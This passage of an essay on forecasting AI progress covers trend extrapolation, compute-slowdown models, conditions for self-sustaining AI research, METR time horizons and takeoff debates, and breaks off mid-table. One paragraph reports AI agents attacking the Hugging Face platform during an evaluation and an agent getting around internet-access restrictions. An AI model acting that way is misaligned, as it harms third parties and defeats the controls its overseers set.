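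Armstrong and Collopy assigned most of the forces themselves, using general knowledge, after the years they were forecasting had already passed, so hindsight may have helped them. *Rule-Based Forecasting*, a later paper by Armstrong, Adya and Collopy, reports that the method's errors are one-third smaller than those of a simple average of forecasts when the forecaster knows the field well, the trend is strong and the forecast reaches far ahead. Without these conditions, the method makes forecasts neither more nor less accurate.

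When different forces act on different parts of a series, forecasters can predict each part separately. Armstrong, Collopy and Yokum tested this method in *Decomposition by Causal Forces*. It more than halved the forecast error for nine series that at least partly met their conditions for using it, and made little difference for three that did not. The method also suits AI progress, because chips, money and research methods face different limits.

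### What a causal account has to supply

Knowing the direction of a force may be enough to reject a forecast, but not to predict a date. Predicting a date requires identifying the drivers, stating how strongly each affects the outcome, and estimating how long each can continue. This causal account should also include an observation that would show it to be wrong.

An epidemic is a simple example. Suppose an infection reaches a town of a million people, and each patient would infect two others within a week if everyone were susceptible. Patients recover after a week and are then immune. If only a fraction *s* of the town is still susceptible, each patient infects 2*s* people. Starting from ten cases, the epidemic goes like this:

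| Week | New cases if they kept doubling | New cases in the model | Still susceptible afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 320 | 320 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 10,240 | 10,040 | 98% |
| 13 | 81,920 | 69,700 | 85% |
| 16 | 655,360 | 195,000 | 36% |
| 17 | 1,310,720 | 142,000 | 22% |

After ten weeks, the case count is still within 2% of perfect doubling, a difference too small to detect in real, noisy data. Extending the line to week 17 would give more new cases than the town has people. We can predict the turning point from how the disease spreads. New cases stop rising when each patient infects only one other person, which happens when half the town is immune.

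Evidence could also contradict the account. If growth slowed while blood tests showed that 95% of the town was still susceptible, something else would have to be slowing it, perhaps people staying at home. If cases kept doubling after half the town had recovered, recovery could not be giving people the lasting immunity that the account assumes.

Armstrong and Collopy had yearly data on ten diseases in China. Whenever growth had begun to slow, they treated the causal forces as opposing the trend and assumed no further change. This reduced the median longer-range error from 133% to 72%. The error was still very large because their method used only the direction of the forces, not the infection rate or the number of susceptible people.

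### The drivers of AI progress

No single driver of AI progress is as easy to count as the susceptible people in an epidemic. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates for most of the candidate drivers. Computing power ("compute") appears several times among them because companies use it both to train the models they release and to run experiments.

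| Driver | How it acts | Estimated growth or size | What could slow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Pays for chips, data and staff | Revenue of AI companies grows about 3-fold a year | Investors losing confidence; the size of the economy |
| Chips and power | Limit the total compute available | Total AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year | Electricity supply; opposition to data centres |
| Training compute | Makes models more capable with the same methods | 4- to 5-fold a year since 2010 | Shortages of money, chips or power |
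| Experimental compute | Lets researchers test new methods | About 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 | The same shortages |
| Algorithmic progress | Achieves the same ability with less compute | 3-fold a year for the main stage of training; one estimate for all stages is 10-fold | Good ideas becoming harder to find |
| Research staff | Think of and test new methods | Total staff of leading companies grew 2- to 3-fold a year | The supply of skilled people |
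| AI's own research work | Writes code and runs experiments | Share of OpenAI's research compute used for this grew 100-fold in six months | Parts of research that AI does badly |

These drivers depend on one another. Companies need money to buy the chips they use for both training and experiments. According to Cunningham and colleagues, AI companies still fund most of their spending with outside investment rather than revenue, so a loss of confidence among investors would slow several of the drivers in the table at once.

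The table also leaves out data, which is hard to measure. Cunningham and colleagues discuss the argument that most supposed algorithmic progress is really progress in choosing and producing training data. If so, a forecaster who expects better algorithms to make up for a shortage of data may be counting the same driver twice.

### A model of a compute slowdown

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turned part of this list into a model. It has two equations:

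$$Y = F(AC), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}$$

*Y* is the 50% time horizon, *C* is training compute and *E* is experimental compute. *A* is algorithmic efficiency, which multiplies the effect of training compute, so doubling it gives the same result from half the compute. The function *F* converts the product of *A* and *C* into a horizon. The positive constant λ sets how much experiments help. The positive constant β makes proportional improvements harder to find as algorithms get better.

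Dividing the second equation by *A* shows that the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *E*^λ/*A*^β. If experimental compute grows steadily, algorithmic efficiency soon settles at a rate that keeps this ratio constant:

$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\, g_E$$

Whitfill and colleagues also assume that training and experimental compute stay in proportion, so that both grow at the rate of total research compute, *g*. The growth rate of the horizon is then

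$$g_Y = \varepsilon\,(g_C + g_A) = \varepsilon\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g$$

Here ε is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1% and the methods stay the same. Horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so according to the equation ε was constant too. If ε stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon, so a doubling time of seven months becomes fourteen. Better algorithms cannot make up the difference in this model, because finding them also takes compute.

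The parallel growth of OpenAI's compute and its models' horizons would be weak evidence for this because, as Granger and Newbold showed, two series that both trend over time can correlate even when they are unrelated. Whitfill and colleagues therefore compared models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in size and compute, but developers trained them with much the same methods and released them at about the same time, so a shared trend over time cannot explain the correlation between compute and horizon.

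The horizon rose roughly in a straight line on logarithmic axes over about four orders of magnitude of compute. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups. The estimated elasticity was about 0.45, which means doubling training compute lengthens the horizon by about 37%. But the researchers inferred many of the horizons from other benchmarks, and the line levelled off somewhat for the largest models. They do not consider the test decisive.

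One forecast bases future compute on OpenAI's spending projections, as reported by The Information. In those projections, growth continues at about its past pace until 2028 and then slows. The forecast puts a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the one-month horizon arrives seven years later than it would if the simple trend continued.

A slowdown in compute growth delays distant thresholds more than near ones. Suppose the growth rate of compute halves when a threshold is still three doublings away. At seven months each, those doublings would have taken 21 months, but they now take 42, so the threshold arrives 21 months late. A threshold six doublings away would arrive 42 months late. The 80% horizon is the shorter one, so it has more doublings left and would be delayed longer.

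Whitfill and colleagues also tested two changes to the model. If research staff contribute to algorithmic progress and their number keeps growing at its old rate, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. If ε falls as compute grows, as it might given the levelling off, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon increases from two years to seven. The delay therefore depends much more on whether returns to compute are diminishing than on the number of researchers.

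The model projects the effect of a compute slowdown, but later measurements have made its starting point out of date. Even at the old pace, one-month tasks are now expected in spring 2028, about when the projected slowdown begins. Becker, who co-wrote the model, writes in *Straight lines on graphs* that he now expects remarkable milestones to arrive before a compute slowdown matters.

The later measurements also test the model. From early 2025 to early 2026, horizons grew about twice as fast as the original trend, so if the model is right, compute growth should also have roughly doubled. If compute growth did not speed up that much, another driver took over, or the gain was partly a product of METR's tasks. Cunningham and colleagues note that data on training compute since 2024 are scarce, so outsiders cannot tell which happened.

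### AI that speeds up AI research

The model assumes that neither human nor AI researchers can improve algorithms without more experimental compute. If they could, AI systems might accelerate their own development on existing chips, and Whitfill and colleagues say that their forecast applies only until that happens. Kwa and colleagues thought AI research would probably be substantially automated once horizons reached tens of hours, which would shorten the remaining time to one-month tasks. They also expected limits on compute to slow the trend somewhat, with more investment in algorithms partly compensating.

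Cunningham, Althoff and their co-authors, who include Whitfill, examine how strong this feedback would have to be. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps researchers find better algorithms. The loop sustains an acceleration without any growth in staff or chips if

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first term is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, where research effort combines people, experiments and AI labour. The second is the proportional increase in research effort that comes from making AI more capable. The third is the gain in capability from better algorithms. If the product of the three terms is below 1, AI still speeds up research, but progress slows once the other inputs stop growing.

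Cunningham and colleagues measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each grown about threefold a year, which makes the first term 1. A 2.7-fold improvement in algorithms adds about 6.5 points, which makes the third term 6.5. For the product of the three terms to exceed 1, the middle term has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point has to raise research effort by more than about 15%.

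They then compare this with what AI seems to have contributed. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released together with its coding tool. Before then, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point (4^(1/16) = 1.09), which makes the product of the three terms about 0.56. For the product to reach 1, the engineers would have had to become almost twelve times as productive over the same 16 points.

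The fourfold figure is the engineers' own estimate, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. But an average over 16 points hides any recent increase, and they expect that each point now adds more than it used to. The result also depends on the other inputs. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the highest estimate in the table, and research effort still grows threefold, the required gain falls to about 7% a point, so the reported 9% would be enough. The calculation suggests that a self-sustaining acceleration is unlikely so far, but it cannot rule one out.

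Even if the loop becomes strong enough, it may not stay that way. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them ten times cheaper. The total cost falls by only 45%, because the other process still costs as much as before. Making the first process another ten times cheaper would cut the remaining cost by less than a tenth. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", which ends unless AI also starts to improve the other process.

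The timing would be hard to read from a chart. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which uses a different model of the same feedback, concludes that AI development can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible, and that progress can be rapid without being self-amplifying. In that model, improvements that organisations share can also make the whole field self-amplifying when no single company is. Forecasters who want early warning should therefore track how much AI contributes to research rather than wait for the capability trend to accelerate.

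### Decisions that stop the training

In 2026 companies also paused training for reasons that neither the fitted lines nor these models include. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). In September it announced a wider pause for its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access (Press Trust of India, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*).

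How much a pause affects a trend depends on how long it lasts and who joins it. At METR's 131-day doubling time, a two-week pause sets the trend back by about a tenth of a doubling. The horizon is then about 7% shorter than it would otherwise have been, a difference far too small to measure. A year-long pause would set the trend back by almost three doublings. But METR's trend follows the best model from any company, so a pause at one company has little effect on it if a close rival carries on.

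Local opposition to data centres can also slow the trend by reducing the supply of compute. Developers cancelled at least 20 data-centre projects because of such opposition in the first three months of 2026, according to a count by The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Cancellations could continue for years, whereas a short pause in training delays one generation of models.

### Drivers that nobody has listed

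All of these accounts are incomplete, and they tend to underestimate how long a trend will last. People who can name what drives a trend can usually also see what will exhaust it, but they cannot foresee a replacement that nobody has invented yet. Someone who attributed AI progress in early 2024 to bigger models and more training text could have been right about the limits of both and still have missed the reasoning models that appeared later that year. Similarly, the airspeed record kept rising after propellers reached their limits because jet engines replaced them.

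The specific cause cited for a trend often has a more general cause behind it. Companies make money from more capable AI, whichever method produces it. When one method stops working, they can still profit from finding another, and researchers who were improving the old method start looking for a new one. This is a reason to expect one S-shaped curve to follow another, which must happen for the overall trend to continue in a straight line.

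This argument doesn't explain why replacements should arrive on time. Interest in AI and funding for it collapsed twice, from about 1974 to 1980 and from the late 1980s through much of the 1990s. Yet the best chess programs improved with no obvious gap in those years, probably because they kept gaining from faster chips. Whether a trend survives a failed method depends on which quantity is measured and what else drives it.

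The famous successes in extending trends with unknown causes are also a selected sample. Extending Spain's pre-2008 economic growth through the following decade would have produced a very poor forecast. Armstrong and Collopy's sample is fairer. In the 22 series whose causal forces they could not identify, extending the trend gave errors about 18% smaller than assuming no change one year ahead, and 36% smaller six years ahead. Where the trend agreed with known forces, the errors were 40% smaller one year ahead and 55% smaller six years ahead.

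These results show that an unexplained trend contains useful information, at least for ordinary economic series over six years, so some critics overstate their case when they say that extending a line without a causal explanation is no better than magic. An unexplained trend is still less informative than one whose causes push in the same direction.

### Revenue that would outgrow the world economy

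The critics have a better case against long extrapolations. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $100 million in 2023 to $30 billion in the spring of 2026, a 300-fold increase in three years. Another three years at this pace would bring it to $9 trillion, and three more years would bring it to $2.7 quadrillion, about 24 times the present output of the whole world. We can tell that the growth will slow down without knowing what causes it.

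Some people reply that AI able to do most human work could enlarge the economy enormously. That is a causal claim, and using the extrapolated revenue as evidence for it would be circular, because the claim is meant to explain how revenue could reach quadrillions in the first place.

Actual revenue can be evidence of transformative AI, but $30 billion a year is weak evidence because a useful, limited tool could plausibly earn that much too. Revenue of several trillion dollars would be much harder to explain without AI taking over a large share of paid work. Similarly, a model that completes month-long tasks would be better evidence about what AI can do than a line on the horizon chart that reaches a month in 2028.

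### When a trend becomes a target

Moore's law is the best-known technological trend that outlived many predictions of its end. In 1965, Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year and predicted that this would continue for another decade. In 1975 he changed the doubling time to two years. A reader's comment on *Straight lines on graphs* quotes Moore as saying that the term "Moore's law" had come to mean almost anything in the industry that "approximates a straight line" on semi-logarithmic paper.

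The trend lasted partly because the industry adopted it as a target. Chip companies planned their products to match it because they expected their competitors to do the same. Equipment makers had to have the next generation of machines ready on the same schedule. From the 1990s, industry groups published roadmaps that listed the technical problems engineers would have to solve by each date. Critics who said a particular technique was near its limit were often right, but the companies had years of warning and a strong reason to develop another.

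In a case like this, the trend continues partly because people expect it to and invest accordingly. A target can coordinate spending and effort, but the size of atoms still limits how far components can shrink, and factories still cost a lot. As each step became more expensive, fewer companies could afford to keep up, and the international roadmap ended in 2016.

Becker writes in *Straight lines on graphs* that the intuition behind extrapolating straight lines drives the goals and forecasts of the major AI companies. If a company expects its rivals to have models with twice the time horizon in a few months, it will spend what it can to keep pace. This makes the trend more likely to continue than present techniques alone would suggest. But these expectations don't relieve a shortage of electricity, and they may direct effort towards the kinds of task that benchmarks measure.

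### When to follow the line and when the story

A causal explanation should override the extrapolated trend when it identifies a driver that has no ready substitute and will run out before the threshold is reached. The explanation needs a quantity and an approximate date, as the epidemic model has, and should agree with measurements of the driver. Evidence that a driver has already slowed is stronger than a prediction that it will. A new cause can also justify departing from the trend. For example, if AI's contribution to research clearly passed the level at which progress sustains its own acceleration, an exponential fitted to earlier years would underestimate later progress.

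The trend line deserves more trust when the argument that it will end concerns only one technique that many people would profit from replacing, when the argument gives no date, or when the same person has already predicted the end several times. A forecaster can still calculate what continuing the trend would require. If training compute kept growing 4.5-fold a year, in ten years companies would need about 3.4 million times as much as today. Anyone who extends the horizon trend that far has to assume that this increase will happen, or that better algorithms or AI systems doing research will make it unnecessary.

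The trend line is a better guide than its causes to METR's next yearly reading, because companies order chips and begin data centres well in advance. The causes matter more for thresholds in the late 2030s, even though nobody knows them precisely. One-month tasks lie between these cases. OpenAI projects that compute will grow at about its past pace until 2028, so if horizons reach a month by then, the trend line and the compute model give nearly the same date. The main causes that could move that date are faster feedback from AI research, which would bring it forward, and a long pause across the leading companies, which would delay it.

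## Whether the threshold on the chart is the one that matters

Even if horizons reach a month in 2028, as both the trend line and the compute model suggest, AI might not be founding companies or making scientific discoveries by then. METR's chart records success on a collection of software tasks, which don't include either activity. Years of accurate readings help predict when the measure will reach a certain level, but not what will happen in the world at that level.

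On the website of If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the problem with perplexity, the measure of how well a language model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as unsure of the next word, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. Forecasters can extend a straight-line trend to predict a future model's perplexity, but they cannot tell from that figure how well the model will play chess. Developers have to build the model and test it to find out. Yudkowsky and Soares think forecasters also cannot tell which point on a graph corresponds to AI that could kill everyone, so their book does not extrapolate graphs to predict dates.

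Their argument is strongest for measures without a natural unit, such as perplexity or points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. After testing several models, developers can work out which scores go with which skills and apply this to the next model, but only within the range of scores they have tested. METR's unit is easier to interpret, since everyone has some idea of what a month's work involves, but it doesn't show what AI systems will do when they reach the threshold.

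### Smooth causes and abrupt effects

A quantity can rise smoothly and still have a sudden effect. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated how often to expect this from AI. Yudkowsky's example is the first critical nuclear pile, built at the University of Chicago in 1942. An hour before the pile became critical, it was almost critical but produced much less power.

In such a pile, each neutron that splits an atom releases more neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The multiplication factor *k* is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in this one. Yudkowsky compares a *k* of 0.999 with a *k* of 1.001, a difference of about 0.2 percent. If the pile starts with 1,000 neutrons, after 10,000 generations it has practically none at the lower value and about 22 million at the higher one.

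Enrico Fermi's team nevertheless predicted when their pile would become critical. Below that point, a steady source of neutrons keeps the total at a level proportional to 1/(1 − *k*), so the reciprocal of the neutron count falls to zero as *k* approaches 1. The physicists measured the count as they added layers of graphite and uranium, so they could estimate which layer would make the pile critical. They succeeded because they knew from theory what to measure and where the threshold was. The condition for self-sustaining AI research is similar, in that a product of three terms has to exceed 1, but nobody can yet measure those terms nearly as well.

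Yudkowsky was responding to Christiano's essay *Takeoff speeds*, which argues that very powerful AI will come before incredibly powerful AI. Christiano expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. In the debate he predicted that AI would become steadily more useful in each field until it contributed as much as people do. Coding assistants, for example, would start out poor, improve gradually, and greatly speed up programming well before any catastrophe. Once AI had doubled the speed of AI research as a whole, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three.

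He thinks most sudden jumps happen because a field had been neglected. He says Go programs improved abruptly because DeepMind, a large laboratory, took over from individual programmers. Such a jump is much harder when many rich companies are already spending all they can.

Yudkowsky replied that people can always find a forerunner in hindsight, but it need not have had a proportionate effect. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, came before AlphaFold 2, but only the second was good enough to start replacing other methods. Chimpanzees have most of the human brain machinery but far less than a tenth of the human effect on the world. Christiano replied to the chimpanzee example that evolution was not selecting for usefulness, whereas AI companies are, so the usefulness of AI should rise more evenly.

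Programming has so far developed much as Christiano expected. Anthropic's progress has nearly doubled in speed, and Infobae reports that METR attributes roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, so it also resembles the first doubling in his account. But this evidence comes from one company and from tasks that are easy to check. It also does not refute Yudkowsky, who likewise expected useful systems to appear before the abrupt change.

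If Christiano is right, smaller versions of the effect should appear below the threshold, so a forecaster who finds none has reason to doubt the forecast. If Yudkowsky is right, finding none is only weak evidence that nothing will happen at the threshold.

### Equal steps on the chart

Nguyen and Fithian examined whether equal steps on METR's scale are equal gains in ability. METR's formula assumes that the log-odds of success fall in a straight line as the logarithm of human time rises. They replaced the straight line with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces:

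$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta\, f(\log_2 t)$$

Here *p* is the chance that an AI system completes a task that takes people time *t*, α is the system's ability, and β sets how strongly difficulty affects success. The function *f* converts human time into difficulty for AI. It need not be linear, but it never decreases as *t* increases, and it is the same for all 26 systems.

Their fuller model uses item-response theory, a statistical method used for exams. It estimates every candidate's ability and every question's difficulty together, from who answered what correctly. A question that only the best candidates answer correctly is rated as hard, however easy it looks. Applied to METR's 228 tasks, the method can rate a task as harder or easier than its length suggests.

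Repeated attempts by one system at one task usually end the same way, and the model also allows for this. If the attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts would be all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Eight attempts at one task are therefore much less informative than one attempt at each of eight tasks.

A flexible curve can fit noise, so Nguyen and Fithian tested theirs on tasks they had left out of the fitting. They divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups, fitted the models to four and predicted the results for the fifth. Both new models did better than the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, the old and new curves are almost the same.

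A system with a 15-minute horizon is only slightly more likely to succeed at tasks of any given length than one with a 4-minute horizon, because the fitted difficulty curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. METR's chart nevertheless places the two systems almost two doublings apart.

Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential growth that METR observed. Their models do not use release dates, so the dates had no influence on how the estimated horizons changed over time. They also plotted the abilities α, after rescaling them, and these matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.996), better than their own corrected horizons did. METR's line may be a good record of ability at these tasks even where its labels in minutes are wrong, but the one-month threshold is one of those labels.

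The tasks they analysed take people at most about 30 hours, and they see no reason to assume that difficulty keeps rising at the same rate beyond that. If difficulty barely rises between 30 hours and 167 hours (a month of work), a model that could do the longest tasks they analysed would soon manage month-long ones. If it rises steeply, the last doublings will need much more progress than the earlier ones did.

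In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis reject the vertical axis altogether. They argue that one could put together a reasonable set of word-counting and question-answering tasks that take people 30 seconds on average, and another set that takes 20 minutes, and GPT-4 would get half of each right. They also ask where songwriting would go on the chart, since Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon and Leonard Cohen worked on "Hallelujah" on and off for half a decade.

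This objection goes too far for METR's collection, where Nguyen and Fithian find that the time a task takes humans predicts AI success well, apart from the flat stretch. The objection is stronger for other kinds of work. Nguyen and Fithian cite two studies that found only a weak link between human time and AI success, one on understanding videos and the other on a wide range of paid work.

### When half the time is not enough

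The main series on METR's chart shows task lengths at which a model succeeds half the time, and many uses need better odds. According to METR, the horizon for any other success rate *p* follows from the same fitted curve:

$$h_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here *h* is the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than this, which implies a β between about 1 and 0.77. For a model with a horizon of 12 hours, such as Claude Opus 4.6, the formula then gives:

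| Required success rate | If the 80% horizon is 4 times shorter | If it is 6 times shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours | 2 hours |
| 90% | 80 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 98% | 15 minutes | 5 minutes |

A model that fails half the time may still help a person who can check a result in a minute. METR notes that some tasks are worth automating only at 98% reliability or more, because mistakes are serious or hard to detect. If time horizons double every 131 days and the curve relating success rate to task length keeps its shape, models will reach 80% reliability at a given task length about 9 to 11 months after reaching 50%, and 98% reliability two years or more after reaching 50%.

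The bottom row of the table is an extrapolation. METR fits only two numbers per model, so better results on very long tasks can lower the estimated 80% horizon. To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each length range, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would appear to be zero.

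### What METR's tasks leave out

The data are thinnest near the threshold. In the collection that METR introduced in January 2026, 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the length of the other 26. One of its researchers has pointed out that a systematic error in these estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. By February, METR (2026) already described the enlarged collection as nearly saturated, meaning the best models could do almost everything in it. Kinniment and colleagues have since added longer tasks, but they say the models' abilities are getting harder to measure.

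The times also depend on who did the tasks and how hard they tried. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* compares Claude Opus 4.5 with METR's human testers to find the task length at which their success rates cross. The figure in the title, about 840,000 years, is absurdly large because the model had almost caught up with testers who had little incentive to do well. If better-motivated people would do about twice as well on the longest tasks, the crossing point falls to 35.9 minutes. The estimated date when AI matches people changes much less, from early to late 2026.

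Every task in METR's collection is self-contained, but most jobs that take months involve other people. Becker suspects that METR's tasks also resemble the ones companies train on. If he is right, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the companies do to avoid overestimating how well models perform real work.

METR's newest tests include work that programs cannot score. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI and that METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A month-long research project requires good judgment of this kind.

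Naam compares the chart with records of how people use AI inside OpenAI and Google. He finds that at OpenAI, the length of real research tasks AI could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict. Performance on real research tasks is closer to the event forecasters care about than any benchmark is. But four months is a very short record, and Anthropic has not published comparable data.

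Time horizons can be much shorter outside software. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that require looking at a screen, partly because models see poorly, and it put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. If horizons for the screen-based tasks also doubled every 131 days, they would trail those for software by only about two years. A sceptic who cites such a gap therefore also has to argue that horizons outside software will grow more slowly.

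### Tasks that AI cannot do at all

Most of these gaps suggest that important events will come later than the chart implies. Erdil's essay for Epoch AI, *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025), argues that extrapolation can also underestimate the pace of progress. He accepts that it is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI already does with minimal competence. But tasks that AI can't do at all provide no useful trend, and a line through scores close to zero may put success decades or centuries away.

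Erdil's main evidence is AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could and could not do. The table does not mention answering questions, reading comprehension, generating images, programming or mathematics, which were among AI's most prominent abilities by 2025. Someone who predicted improvements in the abilities in the table would have missed all five.

Erdil finds the same mistake in a forecast by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would add only about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. Acemoglu multiplied his estimates of the share of tasks that language models could affect (20%), the share of those that would be profitable to automate (23%), and the resulting cost savings (about 15%). Erdil considers this reasonable for somewhat better language models, but he expects AI to become capable of many tasks outside the 20%.

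For such tasks he reasons from the human brain, which shows that they are possible. The brain performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a person has lived for about a billion seconds by the age of 30, so 10²⁴ operations should be enough for training. AI companies already use more than that, so he thinks they mainly lack algorithms as good as the brain's. He assumes that finding such algorithms takes more operations than people have used so far, which is at most about 10³⁰, and no more than 10⁴⁵, his upper limit for what evolution needed. If each of the fifteen orders of magnitude in between is equally likely to contain the required amount, a thousandfold increase by 2030 covers three of them, which gives a 20% chance. Halving this to allow for errors in the estimate gives 10%. He considers that too low, because companies could make up for a worse algorithm by using more computing power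 to train and run the AI model, and could spread the cost of training over all its copies.

The 10% figure depends heavily on treating every order of magnitude as equally likely, just as Laplace's results depend on his prior. The essay is more convincing as a warning about what a trend can predict. A forecaster can use METR's line for longer software tasks, but its slope doesn't indicate when robots will do housework.

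### Which horizon is enough?

Forecasters who agree about the chart can still disagree about which threshold on it matters. In 2025, *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* argued that general AI should be able to invent important new ideas, which takes people at least a month and possibly as long as a PhD. The post therefore predicted human-level AI between the middle of 2030 and 2040. One commenter replied that AI research consists largely of shorter tasks, so a model limited to 12-hour tasks would already speed it up a lot. In 2026 the author added a note saying that the post seemed to have been wrong.

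In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, cut the horizon he thought necessary from three years to one. A factor of three is 1.6 doublings, so at a doubling every 131 days, this change brings a forecast forward by about seven months without any change in the measurements of models.

On an exponential trend, even a large disagreement about where the threshold lies changes the predicted date by only a few years. A five-year PhD is sixty times as long as a month, a difference of 5.9 doublings. Those would take about three years and five months at the old pace of seven months each, or just over two years at 131 days each. The small difference in dates is reassuring only if some horizon is sufficient for the outcome being forecast.

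METR doubts that a horizon of several years has a clear meaning. A three-year horizon might mean that an AI system could replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it could do the whole project alone. METR's January collection contains no tasks in which the model exchanges messages with a person, so its data cannot show which interpretation is right, or whether Kokotajlo's old or new requirement is better.

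### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark shows what can happen when a model reaches the top of a scale. It consists of interactive puzzles without instructions, and people can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best AI model scored about half a percent. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reported two scores for OpenAI's new model, 62.7% and 99.9%, both dated 3 September.

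Both tests used the same model but different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which the foundation uses to compare models from different companies. The other harness included features that OpenAI had designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long game. A forecast that AI would pass 90% by the end of 2026 would therefore have been right or wrong depending on the harness, unless the forecaster had specified one.

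The scores also did not settle what the model's success meant. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3", while the foundation said it was not claiming that the model was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work people can. The newspaper Expansión reported in *AGI has arrived* (2026) that Marcus disputed that it was AGI. There was no agreed account of what a given score showed about a model's abilities outside the test, so both sides could keep their earlier opinions.

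The rapid rise also supports Erdil's warning, because the scores a forecaster could have extrapolated from in March were almost all zeros.

### Writing down the event first

Forecasters can avoid much of this dispute by recording, before a model reaches the threshold, what people should then be able to observe outside the test. Someone who thinks that one-month tasks matter might write:

| 50% horizon reaches | What should follow within a year | What would count against it |
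|---|---|---|
| One week (40 hours) | Software companies give AI week-long jobs and accept about half the results without major repairs | Company records show that AI still completes only jobs of a few hours |
| One month (167 hours) | Companies do the same with month-long projects, and METR's staff find some AI-designed evaluations useful | People still have to divide the projects into short pieces, and the evaluations are still useless |

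The entry should also name the task collection, the harness and the required success rate, and say who will judge the outcome. The forecaster should add how likely each observation would be if the threshold did not matter. If companies would probably hand over week-long jobs anyway because AI had become cheap, their doing so is little evidence that the threshold matters.

Outsiders have to be able to see whether the threshold has been reached. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold of "dramatic acceleration" in its research. Zvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who concluded from her colleagues' November report that the company seemed to have passed it. But as Infobae reports, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, so the public has to rely on METR's judgment.

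Finished work is also better evidence than impressions. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR gave these answers very little weight, because employees had put little effort into them and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

The row for one week gives the forecaster an early test, but its value depends on whether AI's effects arrive gradually or abruptly, which Christiano and Yudkowsky dispute. If horizons pass a week and companies still use AI only for short jobs, someone who expects gradual effects should lower the probability that anything important will happen when horizons reach a month. Someone who expects an abrupt effect can keep the forecast, but should have said so in advance and named some other observation that would change their mind.

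## Working out a date and its uncertainty

A forecaster who has written down a threshold, and what should follow from it, can get a date from one formula. For a quantity that grows exponentially, the time until it crosses the threshold is

$$T = D \,\log_2\frac{H}{h_0}$$

Here *D* is the doubling time, *H* is the threshold and *h*₀ is the present level. The logarithm is the number of doublings remaining, and multiplying it by *D* gives the time in days.

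Suppose the question is when the 50% time horizon will reach a working year, or 2,000 hours. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. Going from 16 hours to 2,000 is an increase by a factor of 125, or 7.0 doublings. A working month of 167 hours is 3.4 doublings away. The three doubling times that METR published in January, each for a different starting year, then give these dates:

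| Doubling time | Working month | Working year | Horizon expected at the end of March 2027 |
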